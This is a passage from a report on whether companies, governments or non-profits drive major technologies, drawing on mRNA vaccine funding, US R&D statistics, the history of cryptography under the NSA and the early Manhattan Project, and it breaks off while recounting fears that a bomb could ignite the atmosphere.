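# Who drives major changes in a technology: companies, governments or non-profit organisations

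## What it means to drive a technology

Companies, governments, universities and non-profit organisations all help make new technologies, usually together. A company may sell a product that began in a university laboratory on a government grant, and its main customer may be another part of the same government. Which of these organisations matters most is partly a historical question, but people who want to make a dangerous technology safer also need to answer it, because whoever steers a technology largely decides whether anyone studies its dangers and whether anyone acts on the findings.

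Driving a technology can mean setting its *direction*, which is the version that gets built and what it is used for, or its *pace*, which is how soon it arrives and how fast it improves and spreads. One organisation may set the direction while another sets the pace. Scientists in universities and public laboratories worked out most of the design of the messenger RNA (mRNA) vaccines against COVID-19 over several decades. In 2020 the US government ordered hundreds of millions of doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. The orders brought the vaccines to the public sooner but did little to change their design. The difference between direction and pace matters for safety because an organisation that can choose a safer design can do more than one that can only speed up or slow down a technology.

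### Kinds of organisation

In this report, a *company* is an organisation that sells what it produces and may pass the profit to its owners. *Government* covers ministries, agencies, armed forces and the laboratories they control. A *non-profit* is a private organisation that distributes no profit, such as a foundation, a charity or an independent institute. *Universities* are named separately. *Researchers* are scientists acting as a group with aims of their own, mostly in universities, whoever pays them. They have a separate category, which overlaps the others, because scientists sometimes pursue or avoid a line of work for reasons that neither their employers nor their funders gave them.

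Statisticians who count research spending face the same sorting problem. *Institutional sectors and classifications for R&D statistics* (2015) is part of the guidelines that the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, publishes for national statistical offices. It divides domestic organisations into business, government, higher education and private non-profit sectors, relying largely on two tests from national accounting. An organisation that sells most of its output at economically significant prices is a business, even if the state controls it. One that doesn't is part of government if a government controls it, and otherwise a private non-profit.

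State universities are hard to classify. Those tests would put some universities in government, some among the non-profits and a few among businesses, depending on the country. The OECD gives higher education its own sector because users of its statistics kept asking for one. It makes sense to do the same here, so this report counts the University of California as a university and not as part of the state government.

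Government laboratories run by contractors are harder to classify. Iowa State University runs Ames National Laboratory for the US Department of Energy, and the Aerospace Corporation runs a research centre for the Air Force, according to the *Master Government List of Federally Funded R&D Centers* from NCSES, the US government's statistical office for science. There are 41 such centres. NCSES's *R&D Spending at Federally Funded R&D Centers Holds Steady in FY 2025* reports that they spent $31.8 billion on research and development that fiscal year, of which $31.3 billion was federal money. A count by who does the work would credit some of this to universities, while a count by who pays would credit nearly all of it to government. Both counts would be correct, so it is sensible to record the government as the payer and the contractor as the one doing the work.

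A company that a foundation controls, such as the Danish drug maker Novo Nordisk, counts as a company because it sells at market prices. The foundation may still matter, because it can choose to forgo profit, but this has to be shown case by case. The OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015* (2015) places non-profit institutions in every sector, both as funders and as performers of research. Its "private non-profit" sector includes only those that statisticians have not assigned to the other three sectors. Official figures for that sector will therefore understate what non-profits do.

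### Six roles

Even with the organisations sorted, "who drove it?" is too coarse a question. At least six jobs need doing, and it helps to ask about each one:

1. Paying for the research and development. Whoever does this is the *funder*.
2. Building, which means carrying out the research and making the product. Whoever does this is the *performer*.
3. Buying the product. A government's purchase is *procurement*, and it can create a market before private buyers exist.
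4. Making the rules: what may go on sale, who may own an invention, what a builder must test.
5. Finding the hazard, if there is one.
6. Reducing the hazard.

One organisation can hold several roles, and one role can move to another organisation without the others moving too. For instance, the source of research funding has shifted over a long period from government to business, but this has not necessarily changed who makes the rules.

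### The mRNA vaccines, role by role

An mRNA vaccine carries the instructions for making one protein of a virus. The recipient's cells make the protein, and the immune system learns to recognise it. In *US public investment in development of mRNA covid-19 vaccines*, Lalani, Nagar and colleagues (2023) tried to work out how large that investment was. They used 121 patents and published histories of the field to list 205 researchers, then searched for the government grants that had funded those researchers' papers. They also identified four inventions that were essential to the vaccines.

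Universities and public laboratories did most of the building at this early stage. Pieter Cullis and colleagues at the University of British Columbia developed the lipid nanoparticle, a tiny fatty shell that protects the mRNA and helps it enter the cell. At the University of Pennsylvania, Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman worked for more than a decade on chemically modifying mRNA so that the body would tolerate it. Barney Graham, first at Vanderbilt University and from 2000 at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), led the work on the shape of a virus's surface protein before it fuses with a cell, which is a better vaccine target than its shape afterwards. Companies were more prominent in the last of the four inventions, a vaccine technology that was safe and effective in people. The German firm CureVac, which the US Department of Defense had funded, began the first human trial, of a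 rabies vaccine, in 2013.

Companies then developed the vaccines. By 2020, Moderna and BioNTech, which worked with Pfizer, had both spent years on mRNA research and trials. *Nurturing Deep Tech to Solve Social Problems* (Okuyama, 2022) compares them with a Japanese company that did not develop an mRNA vaccine quickly, and attributes their speed to that experience as well as to government support. Because the comparison is with a single company, it is only weak evidence against the view that public money alone explains the speed.

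Even the development of Moderna's vaccine was partly public. Three NIH scientists appeared on the initial patent filings, but Moderna later disputed how much they had contributed, and a long legal fight followed. In a press release on 23 January 2020, before the dispute, the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI, 2020) said that an NIH institute had collaborated with Moderna on the design and would run the first clinical trial, while Moderna would manufacture the vaccine.

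Who paid for the mRNA covid-19 vaccines depends on the year. Lalani and colleagues count at least $337 million from the US government before the pandemic: $148 million from BARDA, the agency that develops medicines for emergencies, $116 million from the NIH and $72 million from the Department of Defense. They think the true figure is probably much higher, since they left out $5.9 billion of NIH grants with only an indirect connection. They also left out foreign governments, foundations and private investors. The most serious gap is private investment, which Moderna, Pfizer and BioNTech did not disclose. The study is good evidence that the vaccines depended on public research, but it can't show that the public paid the larger share of their development costs.

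Some of the early money probably mattered more than its size suggests. DARPA, the US military's agency for speculative research, began funding vaccines of this general type in 2011 to protect soldiers from infectious disease. Lalani and colleagues describe this as a "strong guiding signal" that the government thought the technology worth investing in. The early funding influenced the direction of development, though it was a small fraction of what the government later spent to speed it up.

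CEPI was also a funder, but it is hard to classify because it calls itself a partnership of public, private, philanthropic and civil organisations. When it pays for something, governments may be paying indirectly. By January 2020 it had raised a little over $750 million, far less than governments were about to spend, but it acted early. Sixteen days after the new virus was identified, it agreed to pay for Moderna's manufacturing. The first human trial began on 16 March, according to the editorial *Race for a COVID-19 vaccine* (2020). That was less than ten weeks after the virus was identified. CEPI had hoped to get from gene sequence to trial in 16 weeks.

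Governments bought the vaccines. Of the $31.9 billion in US public money that Lalani and colleagues counted up to March 2022, $29.2 billion went on advance orders for two billion doses, a billion of them for donation abroad. The orders cost about 87 times what the US government had spent on the research before the pandemic, and they moved much of the financial risk from the companies to the taxpayer. Advance orders also affected who got vaccinated first, because high-income countries with 14% of the world's population bought 51% of the doses sold in advance.

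Pfizer's and BioNTech's executives have said that they took no US government support to develop their vaccine. Whether this is right depends on which of the government's roles counts as support. The US government was their largest identifiable customer in these figures, at about $20 billion, and they licensed technology that came from US-funded research. BioNTech received their direct development subsidy, $445 million, from the German government.

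Governments made the rules, but those that paid did not use this power to control everything they might have. The US drug regulator authorised both vaccines for emergency use in December 2020. There was little to enforce on price, because US research grants usually set no conditions on what the eventual product may cost. *If Left Unchecked* (Ramachandran, 2023) recounts that in early 2023 Moderna planned to raise the price of its vaccine by nearly 400%, even though NIH scientists had contributed to the work and the public had funded it with billions of dollars. So an organisation can pay for a technology and buy most of it without deciding the terms on which other people get it.

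The remaining task is to find and reduce hazards. Laboratory-made mRNA provoked a strong inflammatory reaction. In 2005 the university researchers Karikó and Weissman made mRNA that avoided it, and in 2008 they reported that pseudouridine, a variant of one of RNA's normal building blocks, reduced inflammation further and made the molecule more stable. Looking for hazards in the finished vaccines was a joint effort. An NIH institute ran Moderna's first safety trial, BARDA put more than $1.7 billion into Moderna's clinical trials, and the NIH spent another $490 million on separate trials.

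The roles have continued to change since then. In August 2025 HHS, the US health department, began winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million and said it would favour other types of vaccine. Its secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., argued that mRNA vaccines protect poorly against infections of the upper airways. According to AJMC, a health-care journal, the vaccine scientist Paul Offit called the decision "just wrong", and his colleague Peter Hotez warned that the federal government might no longer be a reliable driver of biomedical innovation. HHS also cancelled a contract with Moderna for a bird flu vaccine that year. In December the non-profit CEPI provided $54.3 million to cover part of it, according to the trade publication BioSpace. This is weak evidence that non-profits could replace governments as funders, since the money covered only part of a single contract.

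### Extreme risk and safety work

Everyone who hoped to sell a vaccine wanted to solve the inflammation problem, because a vaccine that made people ill would have failed its trials. Other hazards do not keep a product from succeeding. A technology can work as its buyers wish and still carry some chance of a disaster that would mostly harm other people.

An *extreme risk* is a small or uncertain chance of harm so large that the organisation causing it could never pay for it. Because the chance is small or uncertain, a builder may go for years without seeing any sign of trouble, and because the harm is so large, the prospect of paying compensation is a weak reason for care. *Safety work*, whoever does it, is finding out how a technology can do harm and developing ways to prevent or reduce that harm. If a law obliges a company to test its product, making the law is rule-making and the testing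 is safety work.

### The question in AI research

Researchers who study the future of artificial intelligence asked about this fairly early. On 26 January 2015, the research group AI Impacts held a workshop with the economist Robin Hanson on "multipolar" scenarios, which Grace (2015), in *Event*, described as futures in which many agents of similar influence persist. She also proposed surveying military, business and academic projects.

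AI Impacts' *List of multipolar research projects* came out of the workshop. Three of its entries concern how forecasts would change if the military were involved in developing AI, or if industry or academia were "largely responsible" for it. For each, the list suggests reviewing what projects of that kind look like today. Another entry proposes asking AI experts which of the three is most likely to produce AI, and how large the successful project would be. The list also covers whether methods of control from nuclear security and biological weapons would carry over to AI, and what harm from unsafe AI might fall on people other than its developers.

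The list proposed questions for research but did not answer them. Seven years later, Effective Thesis' *Governance of artificial intelligence*, a guide for students choosing a thesis topic, still included one of the workshop's questions, about how far AI development would resemble ordinary software development. It also recommended case studies of earlier technologies as "partial analogies" for advanced AI.

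One weakness of the workshop's wording is that "largely responsible" does not specify for what. Industry was largely responsible for manufacturing the mRNA vaccines, governments for buying them, and universities and public laboratories for much of the design. A forecast that assumed "industry was largely responsible" would have been right about manufacturing but wrong about where the inflammation problem was solved.

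## What counts of many innovations show

The mRNA vaccines are a single case, and governments might have played a much smaller part in another. Researchers can get a broader view by adding up what each type of funder pays for research across a whole country, or by tracing the origins of hundreds of inventions. Money is easier to count than inventions, and yearly figures for research funding in the United States go back to 1953.

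### Who pays for research

Organisations in the US carried out $937 billion of research and development (R&D) in 2023 and an estimated $993 billion in 2024, according to NCSES's *U.S. R&D Totaled $937 Billion in 2023* (2026). Companies paid for about three quarters of this and the federal government for a little under a fifth. In the 1960s the government paid for most of it. These are the percentages for selected years from NCSES's *Trends in U.S. R&D Performance and Funding*:

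| Year | Companies | Federal government | Universities | State and local governments, and non-profits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1953 | 43.5 | 53.9 | 0.7 | 1.8 |
| 1964 | 30.8 | 66.8 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| 1980 | 48.9 | 47.4 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| 2000 | 69.4 | 25.1 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 2023 | 75.5 | 18.3 | 3.1 | 3.1 |

The federal share of R&D funding peaked in 1964, when the government was spending heavily on space research, and companies became the largest funder in 1980. After inflation, the federal government spent nearly twice as much on R&D in 2024 as in 1964, but companies' spending grew about sixteenfold. According to NCSES, federal R&D funding fell from 1.86% of GDP in 1964 to 0.63% in 2024, while business funding rose from under 1% to 2.54%. Some companies tightened their reporting in 2023, so the latest totals aren't fully comparable with earlier ones, but that can't explain a sixty-year trend.

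Companies have carried out more R&D than any other group in every year since 1953, but they have been the largest funder only since 1980. In 1964 they carried out 68% of the country's R&D but paid for only 31%, because the government paid for more than half of the work they did. By 2023 the government was paying for under 5% of companies' R&D. Most federal R&D money now goes elsewhere. According to NCSES, 43% went to the government's own laboratories in 2023, including those that contractors run, and 31% went to universities.

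Scientists do basic research without a particular application in view. The US federal government funded most of it from 1953 until 2012. According to SSTI, a US non-profit that works on innovation policy, the federal share averaged 70% in the 1960s. By 2023 it had fallen to 41%, against 35% for companies, even though federal spending on basic research had grown faster than inflation since 2012. Companies had also funded about a third of basic research in 1953, $154 million of the $460 million total, according to NCSES's *U.S. basic research expenditures, by source of funds and performing sector*, so the 1960s may have been the unusual period.

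Companies spend most of their R&D money on development, which turns knowledge into products. Development makes up two thirds of all US R&D, and companies fund 88% of it. If early research does more to set a technology's direction, and development does more to set its pace, then companies' share of total R&D funding overstates their influence on direction. Roger Beachy, a member of the governing board of the National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency that funds research, argues in NSF's *New report shows that business R&D funding dominates the U.S. R&D enterprise* that only the federal government has invested in every field, at scale and over long periods. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but his claim fits the evidence that business R&D is concentrated in a few sectors, such as information technology and pharmaceuticals.

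Non-profits are small on any of these measures. They fund about 2% of US R&D. Non-profits other than universities carried out $31 billion of R&D in the 2023 fiscal year, and their largest funder was the federal government, according to NCSES's *U.S. Nonprofits Spent $31 Billion on R&D Activities in FY 2023*. NCSES reports that in the previous year the federal government supplied 42% of the money, the non-profits' own funds 27% and companies 13%. Non-profits also gave universities $6.7 billion for R&D in 2024, slightly more than companies gave but about a tenth of the federal contribution, according to NCSES's *Higher education R&D expenditures, by source of funds*.

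A foundation could still matter a great deal by funding work that nobody else would, but its contribution would barely show in national totals of research spending. Those totals also leave out procurement, such as the US military's early purchases of computer chips, and they include all the money spent on research that failed.

### Tracing the successes

Other researchers have started from successful inventions and worked backwards. In *Where Do Innovations Come From?* (2008), the sociologists Fred Block and Matthew Keller looked up which organisations had developed the winners of *R&D Magazine*'s annual awards in a sample of years between the 1970s and 2006. The awards went to about a hundred new products a year that the magazine's judges thought especially significant. In the 1970s, large companies working alone produced about 80% of the American winners. By the 2000s, about two thirds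 came from collaborations, many of them with federal laboratories or universities.

Companies were winning a shrinking share of the prizes on their own even as they paid for a growing share of the country's research. This could happen if they had moved their money towards development and were getting more of their ideas from outside. The prize is a shaky measure, though, because inventors had to enter for it, and the trend may reflect a change in who entered rather than in who invented. A federal laboratory that wants to show Congress it is useful has a reason to enter, while a company that would rather keep quiet about its methods does not.

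In *Government-Funded Research Increasingly Fuels Innovation* (2019), Lee Fleming and colleagues examined how many US patents since the 1920s relied on federal research. They counted a patent if the government owned it, if it acknowledged government support, or if it cited a patent or scientific paper with such support. Nearly a third of recent patents met at least one of these conditions. The last condition is generous, because an engineer may cite a paper that the invention didn't need. The count also gives trivial and important patents equal weight.

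Ekaterina Galkina Cleary and colleagues (2018) searched for papers about each of the 210 new medicines that the US drug regulator approved from 2010 to 2016, or about the molecule in the body that each medicine acts on (its target). They found that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded research connected with every one, at a cost of more than $100 billion. Over 90% of that money went to research on the targets, and the rest to research on the drugs themselves. This is good evidence about how public science and drug companies divide the work, but poor evidence about how much any particular drug owed to the NIH, because a well-known target attracts thousands of papers and some of them will have had NIH money. Since every drug had a link to NIH funding, such links can't be used to identify the drugs that needed public research.

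These three studies don't compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise. Daniel Gross and Bhaven Sampat came closer to doing so in *America, Jump-Started* (2023). During the Second World War, a temporary federal agency, the Office of Scientific Research and Development, placed more than 2,000 research contracts with companies and universities, on subjects such as radar. Gross and Sampat compared places and fields that received a lot of this work with others that received little. The places with more contracts went on to produce more patents in the same fields until at least the 1970s, long after the agency had closed. American invention as a whole also shifted towards the fields the agency had funded.

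That is evidence that government changed the direction of technology as well as its pace. The main worry is that officials in a hurry gave contracts to places that were already strong and might have grown anyway. War is also unusual because a government can set goals that few people dispute and buys the results itself.

### Why the counts conflict

Two studies funded by the US government in the 1960s reached opposite conclusions about how much innovation depends on research done without a practical purpose. The Defense Department's Project Hindsight traced 20 weapon systems back to about 700 research advances that had made them possible. It classed 91% of these advances as technology and 9% as science, and only 0.3% of the total as science done without a practical purpose. TRACES, a later study funded by the National Science Foundation, traced five innovations, including the contraceptive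 pill and the video recorder, back to their origins. It found that about 70% of the key events were research with no particular application in mind.

A large part of the difference comes from how far back each study looked. Project Hindsight covered roughly 20 years and TRACES about 50. Undirected research tends to come decades before the product, so a short search will miss most of it. The choice of cases mattered too. Project Hindsight studied weapons, and a new missile usually improves on the last one, while TRACES included the contraceptive pill, which needed new knowledge about hormones. Each result also suited the agency behind the study, since the Defense Department, which ran Project Hindsight, mostly funded research with a purpose, and the NSF, which commissioned TRACES, existed to fund undirected research.

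The result of the vaccine study by Lalani and colleagues also depends on how far back it looks. If they had started from January 2020 instead of going back decades, they would have found companies and a very large government order behind the vaccines.

### The entrepreneurial state

In *The Entrepreneurial State* (2013), the economist Mariana Mazzucato uses evidence of this kind to argue that the US government has done much more than correct market failures, and has been the leading risk-taker, investing in new technologies before companies would. Her best-known example is the smartphone. Public money had helped create satellite navigation, touch screens and voice recognition before Apple combined them into a product people wanted to buy.

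Alberto Mingardi, who directs a free-market think tank in Italy, finds the argument unconvincing and often self-contradictory. He and the economic historian Deirdre McCloskey argue at greater length in *The Myth of the Entrepreneurial State* (2020) that government money in an invention's past does not show that the government caused the invention, let alone that it meant to. They give most of the credit to large numbers of people trying things out in markets and dropping what customers don't want.

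Other critics accept more of the history. *The Economist*'s review praised Mazzucato for recognising what governments had done, but complained that she overlooked the many public investments that failed. In *The Guardian* in 2014, Stian Westlake cited work by the economist Jonathan Haskel suggesting that spending on areas such as design, business models and supply chains is about eight times spending on R&D. If that is right, a history of the smartphone that covers only its components leaves out most of what Apple paid for.

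The two sides mostly agree about who paid for satellite navigation. They disagree about what would have happened without the public money, and about whether the officials who spent it were choosing a direction or buying something for the armed forces that later turned out to have other uses. More success stories won't settle either point. Comparing everything a public agency funded, including the failures, with the record of private investors would help. Following research proposals that only just won public funding and others that only just missed it would help even more. If the unsuccessful applicants found money elsewhere and did equally well, Mingardi and McCloskey would have the better case. Records from before the results were known would help show what the officials intended.

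The wartime contracts are the closest these studies come to such a test, and they support Mazzucato's claim that public money can redirect whole fields for decades. They give much weaker support to the idea that governments are good at choosing commercial technologies in peacetime.

### Leung's life-cycle model

Some of this disagreement would disappear if the leading organisation changed as a technology aged. In her Oxford doctoral thesis, *Who will govern artificial intelligence?*, Leung (2019) proposes a pattern for such changes in "strategic general purpose technologies", meaning those that could have great economic value and also affect national security. She tests the pattern on American aerospace, biotechnology and cryptography before using it to make predictions about AI.

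The model has three groups of actors: the state, firms and researchers. In the first phase, researchers make the basic discoveries, usually with state money, because the state can tolerate more risk than firms. In the second, firms turn the discoveries into products, pay for more of the research and become better at that research than anyone else. In the third, the technology is widespread and the groups fight over who controls it. The state now depends on firms for the best technology, but it also tries harder to stop them from spreading it abroad.

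Cryptography, the science of keeping messages secret, follows this pattern closely. Until the 1970s it was more or less a government monopoly. In the US, the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones, employed many of the leading researchers and kept their work classified. Two people also had to share a secret key before they could communicate securely. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, at Stanford, published a way around this. In public-key cryptography, each person has a public key that anyone can use to lock a message and a private key that unlocks it. Two years later, three researchers at MIT published RSA, the first working version.

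Mathematicians at GCHQ, the NSA's British counterpart, had discovered the same ideas a few years earlier, but GCHQ kept them secret until 1997, so the earlier discovery made almost no difference to what other people could use. The university researchers changed the technology's direction because they published their work.

The NSA tried hard to stop further publication. In 1977 its officials told the head of computing research at the NSF, the main funder of open work on cryptography, that the law gave the NSA sole control of such research. When he challenged this, they backed down and settled for reviewing grant proposals. An NSA employee warned a professional society that papers at its next conference might break the law, but the conference went ahead. In 1978 the agency put secrecy orders on two patent applications from inventors outside government, but withdrew both after public protests.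 It eventually got a voluntary scheme under which many researchers sent it their papers before publication. Leung reports that the agency suggested changes to fewer than 10% of them. The federal government funded much of this research but could not control its publication.

The NSA had more influence over products. In 1975 the National Bureau of Standards, a federal agency, asked for an encryption method that both government offices and private businesses could use. IBM offered one. At the NSA's insistence, IBM cut the length of the key by more than half, which made messages much easier to break by trying every possible key. The bureau adopted the weakened version in 1977 as the Data Encryption Standard.

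Demand for encryption grew in the 1980s as banks and other businesses sent more data over computer networks. The NSA tried to replace the existing standard with sealed chips of its own design, but companies had already spent a lot on that standard and suspected that the agency could read whatever the chips encrypted. The bureau renewed the standard in 1988 over the NSA's objections. But the NSA had also noticed that private companies could build what it needed more cheaply, and it started a programme to help them bring approved products to market.

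The largest fight came in 1993, when the Clinton administration introduced the Clipper chip. The chip offered strong encryption for telephone calls, but the government would hold a copy of the keys so that police with legal authority could listen in. Officials made the chip's encryption method a federal standard, promised looser export rules for products that contained it, and had the Justice Department buy about 9,000 devices from AT&T to start the market. Other buyers took fewer than 8,000. Few foreign customers wanted a product that American police could open, and American buyers had alternatives. The vaccine orders had worked because people wanted the vaccine, but government purchases could not create a market for a feature that most customers would have paid to avoid.

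Export rules were more effective. Companies needed a licence to export strong encryption, and the government rarely gave one. Many therefore sold a single weak product both at home and abroad, so the rules also weakened the security of Americans. Even the FBI conceded that the controls might have slowed the spread of encryption in the US. For about a decade, the government affected both the direction and the pace of a technology that it no longer led. It relaxed the rules between 1998 and 2000, after years of pressure from industry and members of Congress, and after foreign firms had begun to sell strong encryption. Researchers had meanwhile challenged the rules in court. Daniel Bernstein, who wanted to publish an encryption program, won rulings from a district court and an appeals panel that the controls violated free speech.

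By then the government had become a customer. In 2001 it adopted a new standard designed by a Belgian team, which the NSA approved two years later for classified information. The NSA also paid the company Certicom $25 million to license patents on another method. A 2016 survey found 865 encryption products on the world market, 546 of them from outside the US. The vast majority came from private companies.

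The conflict returned in 2013, when Edward Snowden leaked documents showing that the NSA had been secretly weakening commercial encryption. Apple and Google, which sell to the public, announced in 2014 that they would encrypt phones by default. In 2016 Apple refused to help the FBI unlock a phone that had belonged to an attacker in a mass shooting. Companies the public rarely thinks about, such as telephone carriers, were more willing to cooperate. Reuters reported that a security firm had accepted $10 million from the NSA to make a weak random number generator the default in its products.

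Cryptography has two hazards, and different organisations worked on each. The NSA and the FBI warned that strong encryption would hide criminals and foreign enemies. The other hazard is weak encryption that leaves everyone exposed, and mostly people outside government found the examples. Researchers at AT&T showed that users could easily get round the Clipper chip's police access, although their own company was selling the devices. Two Microsoft researchers found the weakness in the random-number method in 2007, six years before the leaks. The NSA was responsible for protecting American communications and had as much expertise as anyone, but it also wanted some of the weaknesses kept, so it had a reason to leave them alone.

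### How well the model did

Leung's summary tables compare 24 predictions with each of the three histories. By a simple count, cryptography matches 21 of them, biotechnology 18 and aerospace 14. The best-supported prediction is that state funding gives way to funding from firms, which happened in all three. The change was smallest in cryptography, where early research cost little. In all three, firms also became better at innovating, and the state came to depend on their products and tried harder to keep them from foreign rivals.

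These are hard to treat as three separate confirmations, because all the cases are American and in each of them the shift to private funding came while companies were overtaking the government as funders of research across the whole economy. Between 1964 and 2000, companies' share of US research funding rose from 31% to 69%. Almost any technology that matured in those years would show the same shift, whether or not technologies have a life cycle. Cases from other countries, or from before 1940, would help to separate the effect of a technology's age from the effect of the period.

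The predictions about public concern did worst. Leung expected the public to increasingly constrain both firms and the state, and researchers to gain influence by speaking for the public. The cases were too inconsistent to give her much confidence in these predictions. Cryptography was the only case in which firms faced a public backlash for working with the state. Researchers and firms clashed over ethics and social consequences in just one case, biotechnology, where they disagreed mainly about patents and openness.

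She offers three explanations for the mismatches. First, it mattered whether a technology began as a military or a civilian project. The state put security first in aerospace and cryptography, but in biotechnology it put economic growth first and worried about risk only much later. Second, some industries need the state as a customer to survive. Aerospace firms mostly do, and even newer ones such as SpaceX compete for government contracts, so the state has kept more power over them. Third, only some firms depend on the goodwill of ordinary consumers, which would account for the difference between Apple and the telephone carriers.

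These explanations are plausible, but Leung drew them from the same three histories they are meant to explain, so they still need testing on other cases. The point about customers seems the most useful for anyone interested in safety. If it is right, a government that remains the main buyer can keep influencing a technology's direction long after it stops paying for most of the research.

The model does not treat non-profits separately, although they appear in the history. Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, a campaign group, collected nearly 50,000 signatures against the Clipper chip. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a non-profit that defends civil liberties online, built a machine that broke the Data Encryption Standard by trying keys until one worked. This proved what critics had argued for two decades, that the key was too short. The machine cost less than $250,000,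 far too little to show up in any national count of research spending.

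## Nuclear weapons and nuclear power

Nuclear technology began in academic research. In 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, in Berlin, discovered nuclear fission, in which the nucleus of a uranium atom splits in two and releases a great deal of energy. If each split also released enough neutrons to split other nuclei, it would start a chain reaction, which could possibly be used in a bomb. Within four years the US Army was running a huge project to build one, and companies built and ran most of the project's factories. From the 1950s companies also owned nuclear power stations, but only after Congress had limited their liability for a serious accident.

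### From university physicists to the US Army

The Hungarian-born physicist Leo Szilard thought of a nuclear chain reaction before anyone knew how to start one, and patented the idea in secret in 1934. Katja Grace later studied his career for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI. She wanted to know whether he had foreseen a dangerous technology and made it less dangerous. MIRI's *New report* (2015) summarises her conclusions, which nobody had separately vetted. She could not tell whether Szilard meant the patent to keep the idea secret or to bring it to the military's attention, but it did neither.

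In early 1939 Leo Szilard tried to keep other people's results secret too. He had a guest appointment at Columbia University and was paying for his experiments with borrowed money, according to OSTI's *Leo Szilard*, a US government history page. On 2 February he wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris. By his own account in *The Intellectual Migration*, he suggested that physicists in Britain, France and the US discuss chain reactions privately and publish nothing if uranium turned out to emit neutrons.

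Leading American and British physicists agreed to withhold publication. Joliot-Curie refused, apparently because an American journal had already printed a letter from someone who had not yet heard of the agreement. The physicist Henry Smyth gives this explanation in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the US government's official account of the atomic bomb project, and writes that publication then continued freely for about another year. Grace concluded that Joliot-Curie's paper led several governments to start nuclear weapons programmes.

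A second attempt worked better. In April 1940 the physicist Gregory Breit proposed a committee to control what American journals published. Editors sent the committee papers they were unsure about, and its members advised whether to print them. Participation was voluntary. Smyth called the scheme very successful, though he noted that most physicists soon joined secret war work and had little left to submit. It resembled the National Security Agency's later arrangement with cryptographers, except that the researchers themselves had asked for it. Grace thinks Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project, but that this may have made little difference because Germany fell far behind for other reasons.

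Szilard also wanted the government to pay for research. In the summer of 1939 he and Eugene Wigner persuaded Albert Einstein to write to President Roosevelt, and Alexander Sachs, a New York financier, delivered the letter that autumn. Physics World's *Leo Szilard* credits the letter with eventually leading to the Manhattan Project, the Army's bomb programme. According to MIRI's summary, however, Grace found that the letter led to an advisory committee that does not seem to have caused the later acceleration.

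The budgets support her account. The committee's first grant was $6,000. By November 1941 the government had approved 16 uranium projects worth about $300,000 in total, while a single radar laboratory at MIT had a budget of several million dollars.

Smyth attributes the change in 1941 to several reviews and to pressure from many physicists. That summer Vannevar Bush, who directed the wartime Office of Scientific Research and Development, learned that British scientists thought a bomb was feasible. He took their views to Roosevelt before an American review committee led by the physicist Arthur Compton had finished its work. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, Roosevelt told Bush to find out whether a bomb could be built and what it would cost, but not to start production without further permission. Compton's committee reported in November and was more cautious than the British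 but still encouraging.

The sums grew quickly after that. General Leslie Groves, whom the Army put in charge in September 1942, recalled in his memoir that nobody expected the project to cost as much as $100 million. Isegoria's blog post *It was much less than our total over-all spending in a normal* (2025) reproduces the passage. The final figure below is from Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*.

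| Date | Amount | What it was |
|---|---|---|
| February 1940 | $6,000 | First money from the Army and Navy, for materials |
| November 1940 | $40,000 | First contract under the new research committee, with Columbia University |
| July 1941 | $267,000 | Further research, after the first review |
| November 1941 | About $300,000 | Total for all 16 approved projects |
| November 1941 | $50–100 million | Compton's estimate for separating the uranium |
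| September 1942 | Under $100 million | Expected cost of the whole project |
| End of 1945 | $1.89 billion | Actual cost from 1942 |

The Manhattan Project's final cost was more than 6,000 times what the government had approved by November 1941. Most of it paid for factories. On his blog Restricted Data, the historian Alex Wellerstein calculates that 63% went to Oak Ridge in Tennessee and 21% to Hanford in Washington state, the two places where the project made its nuclear material. Everything else, including the laboratory at Los Alamos, accounted for the remaining 16%.

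Companies ran these factories for the Army. Union Carbide and Tennessee Eastman operated large plants at Oak Ridge, and DuPont built and operated Hanford. DuPont was reluctant to take the work because critics had accused it of profiteering in the First World War. It accepted a fee of one dollar, and the government agreed to cover its losses from the unusual hazards of the work. DuPont still affected the project's pace. Its engineers insisted on spare capacity in the first Hanford reactor. Some of the physicists thought this was a waste of time, but the reactor turned out to need it.

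The state's main effect was to speed up development. The project went from laboratory research to a finished weapon in two and a half years, which Atomic Archive describes as a major industrial achievement for any large organisation. No university could have paid for this, and no company had a reason to, because the only possible buyer was a government. *Reflections on Making the Atomic Bomb*, an online essay, suggests that without the project the bomb would have arrived several years later, and that several countries would then have built it at about the same time. The claim about several countries is speculative, but the delay is easier to believe, since British, German and Soviet physicists also understood the principle and none of their countries had a bomb by 1945.

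The government had less influence on the direction of the technology. The physicists had identified the options by November 1939, when the advisory committee's first report mentioned both atomic power and an atomic bomb. The government decided to put the bomb first. Many of the scientists wanted this too, because they feared a German bomb. *The atomic bomb* (2026) points out that a notable fraction of them were Jewish refugees from the Nazis.

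Once the Army was in charge, very few people could have stopped the work. Smyth lists the six people who discussed general policy from late 1941: the president, the vice-president, the secretary of war, the Army's chief of staff, Bush, and Bush's colleague James Conant. Harry Truman had to be briefed on the project after he became president in 1945, according to the National Constitution Center's *On this day, FDR approves funding the Manhattan Project*.

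### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

The people running the project sometimes hid risks from those who might have objected. In December 1942 Enrico Fermi started the first artificial nuclear reactor under the stands of a football field at the University of Chicago. His superior, Compton, knew that an uncontrolled reaction in the middle of a city would be a disaster. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) recounts that Compton chose not to tell the university's president, Robert Hutchins. Compton later explained that Hutchins, thinking of the university's welfare, could only have said no.

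Compton also heard about a much larger danger. In 1942 a small group of physicists met at Berkeley to discuss how a bomb might work. Edward Teller asked whether the heat of the explosion could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. If that released enough energy to make more nitrogen fuse, the whole atmosphere might burn. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon direct Los Alamos, was alarmed enough to travel to see Compton about it.

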